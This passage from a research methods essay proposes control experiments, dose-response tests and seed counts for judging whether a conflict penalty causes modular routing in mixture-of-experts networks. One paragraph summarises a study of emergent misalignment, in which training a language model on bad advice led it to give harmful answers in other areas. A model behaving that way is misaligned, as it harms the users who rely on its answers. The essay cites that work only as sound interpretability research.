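| Two domains | Reversed for one value of the marker | By marker | By domain |

The first row has two tasks without conflict, and the second has one task with conflicting examples. The published experiment resembles the third row, where both explanations predict the same result. The experiment in the fourth row would distinguish between them.

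To score a run, researchers would calculate the mutual information between marker and expert and divide it by its maximum, ln 2, then do the same for domain and expert. A network that divides the inputs exactly by marker scores 1 for marker and 0 for domain. A network with a separate expert for each combination scores 1 for both. Every row also needs runs with the penalty off, because training on prediction error alone can teach a router to follow the marker. The penalty's contribution is the difference between the scores with and without it.

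Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, built a planted partition from natural text. They trained models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, and compared learned routers with a reference router that reserved four of the 32 experts for each language. They scored each learned router by its routing purity:

purity = average over experts of the largest share that one language has among the expert's tokens

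With eight equally common languages, purity is about 1/8 for a router that ignores language and 1 for a router that sends each expert only one language.

Falke and colleagues' reference router beat every learned router they tested, but only when it applied to about half of the tokens, the ones most typical of one language. When it routed all tokens by language, the model did worse than with learned routing, probably because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language. A planted partition can therefore be real without being the best way to divide all the inputs. Researchers should check that the partition helps the network before they count a failure to find it as a fault.

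Planted structure can also reveal that a method fails despite good scores. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. CDSP-MoE could similarly reach high accuracy and sparsity without finding the planted division.

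### Varying the strength of the penalty

If conflict causes the division, a stronger penalty should produce a clearer division, at least up to a point. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this kind of dose-response test to study why training a language model on bad advice in one area can make it give harmful answers in others. Nadaf had found a few directions in the model's activity that seemed responsible. When Nadaf added them to an untouched model, the share of harmful answers rose with the dose to 45.4%. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

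Nadaf also removed the directions throughout training. The share of harmful answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the original directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. A strong intervention can therefore have the expected effect partly because it damages the network. For CDSP-MoE, researchers should report accuracy at every dose.

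Changing only the weight of the conflict penalty may not change how strongly it affects training. If a link's only substantial gradient comes from the penalty, and its conflict score stays at 0.02, that gradient is 0.2 at the published weight of 10 and 0.002 at a weight of 0.1. Both are much larger than the L1 gradient of 0.0001, so AdamW would lower the link's entry by about 0.05 per step in either case. This is also inferred from the published settings. Similar results across this range could therefore come from the optimiser, and would not be evidence against conflict as the cause of modules.

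Plain gradient descent on the topology matrix avoids the problem. With the same learning rate, the entry would fall by 0.01 per step at a weight of 10, by 0.001 at a weight of 1 and by 0.0001 at a weight of 0.1. Researchers could then train the full and shuffled versions at each of these weights and at zero. If the location of the conflict matters, the gap between the two versions should grow with the weight. It may shrink again at very high weights, where both networks lose links they need.

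### How many runs the grouping needs

Three datasets can form a pair and a single in three ways. If all three are equally likely, a single run matches Gan and Lei's prediction, with both kinds of symbol together, by chance one time in three. Three independent seeds would all match it with a probability of

(1/3)³ = 1/27

or about 3.7%. They would agree on some grouping, whichever it is, one time in nine, so the prediction has to come first. Four matches in five runs would have a probability of 4.5%, and five in six a probability of 1.8%.

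Researchers also need to choose the epoch in advance, because the grouping can change during training. If the groupings at two epochs were independent, at least one of them would match the prediction five times in nine.

More test examples can't replace more seeds. Gopinath and colleagues tested their routers on 12,000 sentences, so chance in the choice of sentences hardly mattered. With English and German mixed from the start, the first seed gave a mutual information of 0.646 for English words and 0.112 for German words in the layer they compared. The second seed gave 0.078 for English and 0.213 for German. The difference was clear within each run, but the language with the higher value changed with the seed. The features a sparse autoencoder learns can also depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that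 only 30% of the features in one large autoencoder reappeared with other seeds.

A bigger problem is that the three groupings are probably not equally likely. If the appearance of the images leads to the predicted grouping in 80% of runs, three seeds will all match it 51% of the time even if conflict has no effect. The runs with the penalty off would reveal this bias. For each seed, researchers would compare the grouping with and without the penalty, and count only the seeds where exactly one of the two matches the prediction. If the penalty makes no difference, the match is equally likely to occur with or without it. The probability that all five of five such seeds match only with the penalty would then be 1/32, or about 3%.

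Using more datasets would make each run more informative. Six datasets can be split into two groups in 31 ways. If all 31 were equally likely, one run that separated three kinds of symbol from three kinds of object would be slightly stronger evidence than three runs with three datasets that all gave the predicted split.

### Meaning or pixels

A grouping that recurs with every seed may still be unrelated to meaning. Visual density could explain why the router first grouped Japanese characters with clothing. The final grouping of Japanese characters with digits could also come from pixels, because both are strokes on an empty background.

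The router's design makes this plausible. It multiplies a normalised representation of the image by a weight matrix, so images with similar representations get similar scores. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that for linear routers like this one, similarity between representations is enough to explain which inputs use the same experts. Training can make the representations of images with similar meanings more alike, but representations may also be similar because the images look alike.

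Researchers could first describe each image without a neural network, using a few simple numbers such as average brightness, share of bright pixels and total edge length. If clustering the images by these numbers alone separates clothing from symbols, the published grouping is no evidence of meaning.

A better test would use four datasets in which meaning and appearance vary separately.

| | Thin strokes | Filled areas |
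|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Handwritten digits | Thick letters filled with fabric texture |
| Clothing | Outlines of shirts and shoes | Photographs of coats and bags |

A router that groups datasets by meaning should put the digits with the letters and the outlines with the photographs, while one that groups them by appearance should put the digits with the outlines and the letters with the photographs. Researchers could make the outlines from Fashion-MNIST by keeping only the edges. No two datasets should share a class, or the router might group them because they have the same correct answers. The datasets in each column should have the same average brightness.

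This experiment tests the fourth premise more than the fifth. A conflict penalty could cause a router to divide images by stroke thickness, and a router could divide them by meaning without any penalty.

### What each result would mean

Researchers should choose one main comparison before the first run, preferably between real and shuffled scores without task IDs, because with so many versions some difference is likely to appear by chance. "Separation" in the table means mutual information between dataset and expert under blind inference, averaged over seeds.

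| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Conflict scores stay at zero throughout | The experiment has not tested the penalty |
| Separation is as high with the penalty off | The penalty is unnecessary, and the fifth premise fails for this network |
| A frozen router or the untrained network separates the datasets equally well | The division comes from the images and the initial weights |
| The penalty helps, but random pruning or L1 helps as much | Sparsity explains the effect |
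| The penalty helps, but shuffled or noise scores help as much | Pruning matters, but there is no evidence that the location of conflict does |
| Real scores beat shuffled ones only when the router sees task IDs | Conflict strengthens a division that depends on labels |
| Real scores beat all controls without IDs, but the grouping changes with the seed | Conflict helps to create modules but does not determine which datasets share one |
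| Real scores beat all controls, but the four datasets group by appearance | Conflict contributes to modules that do not follow meaning |
| Removing an expert does no more selective damage than removing matched random groups | The router divides the inputs, but the experts are not shown to be specialised |
| The network does not find a planted conflict boundary that would help it | The penalty does not work as described, at least with these settings |
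| Real scores beat all controls without IDs, the gap grows with the dose, and the penalty makes the network follow the marker when marker and domain disagree | Conflict causes the division in small networks of this kind, as the fifth premise claims |
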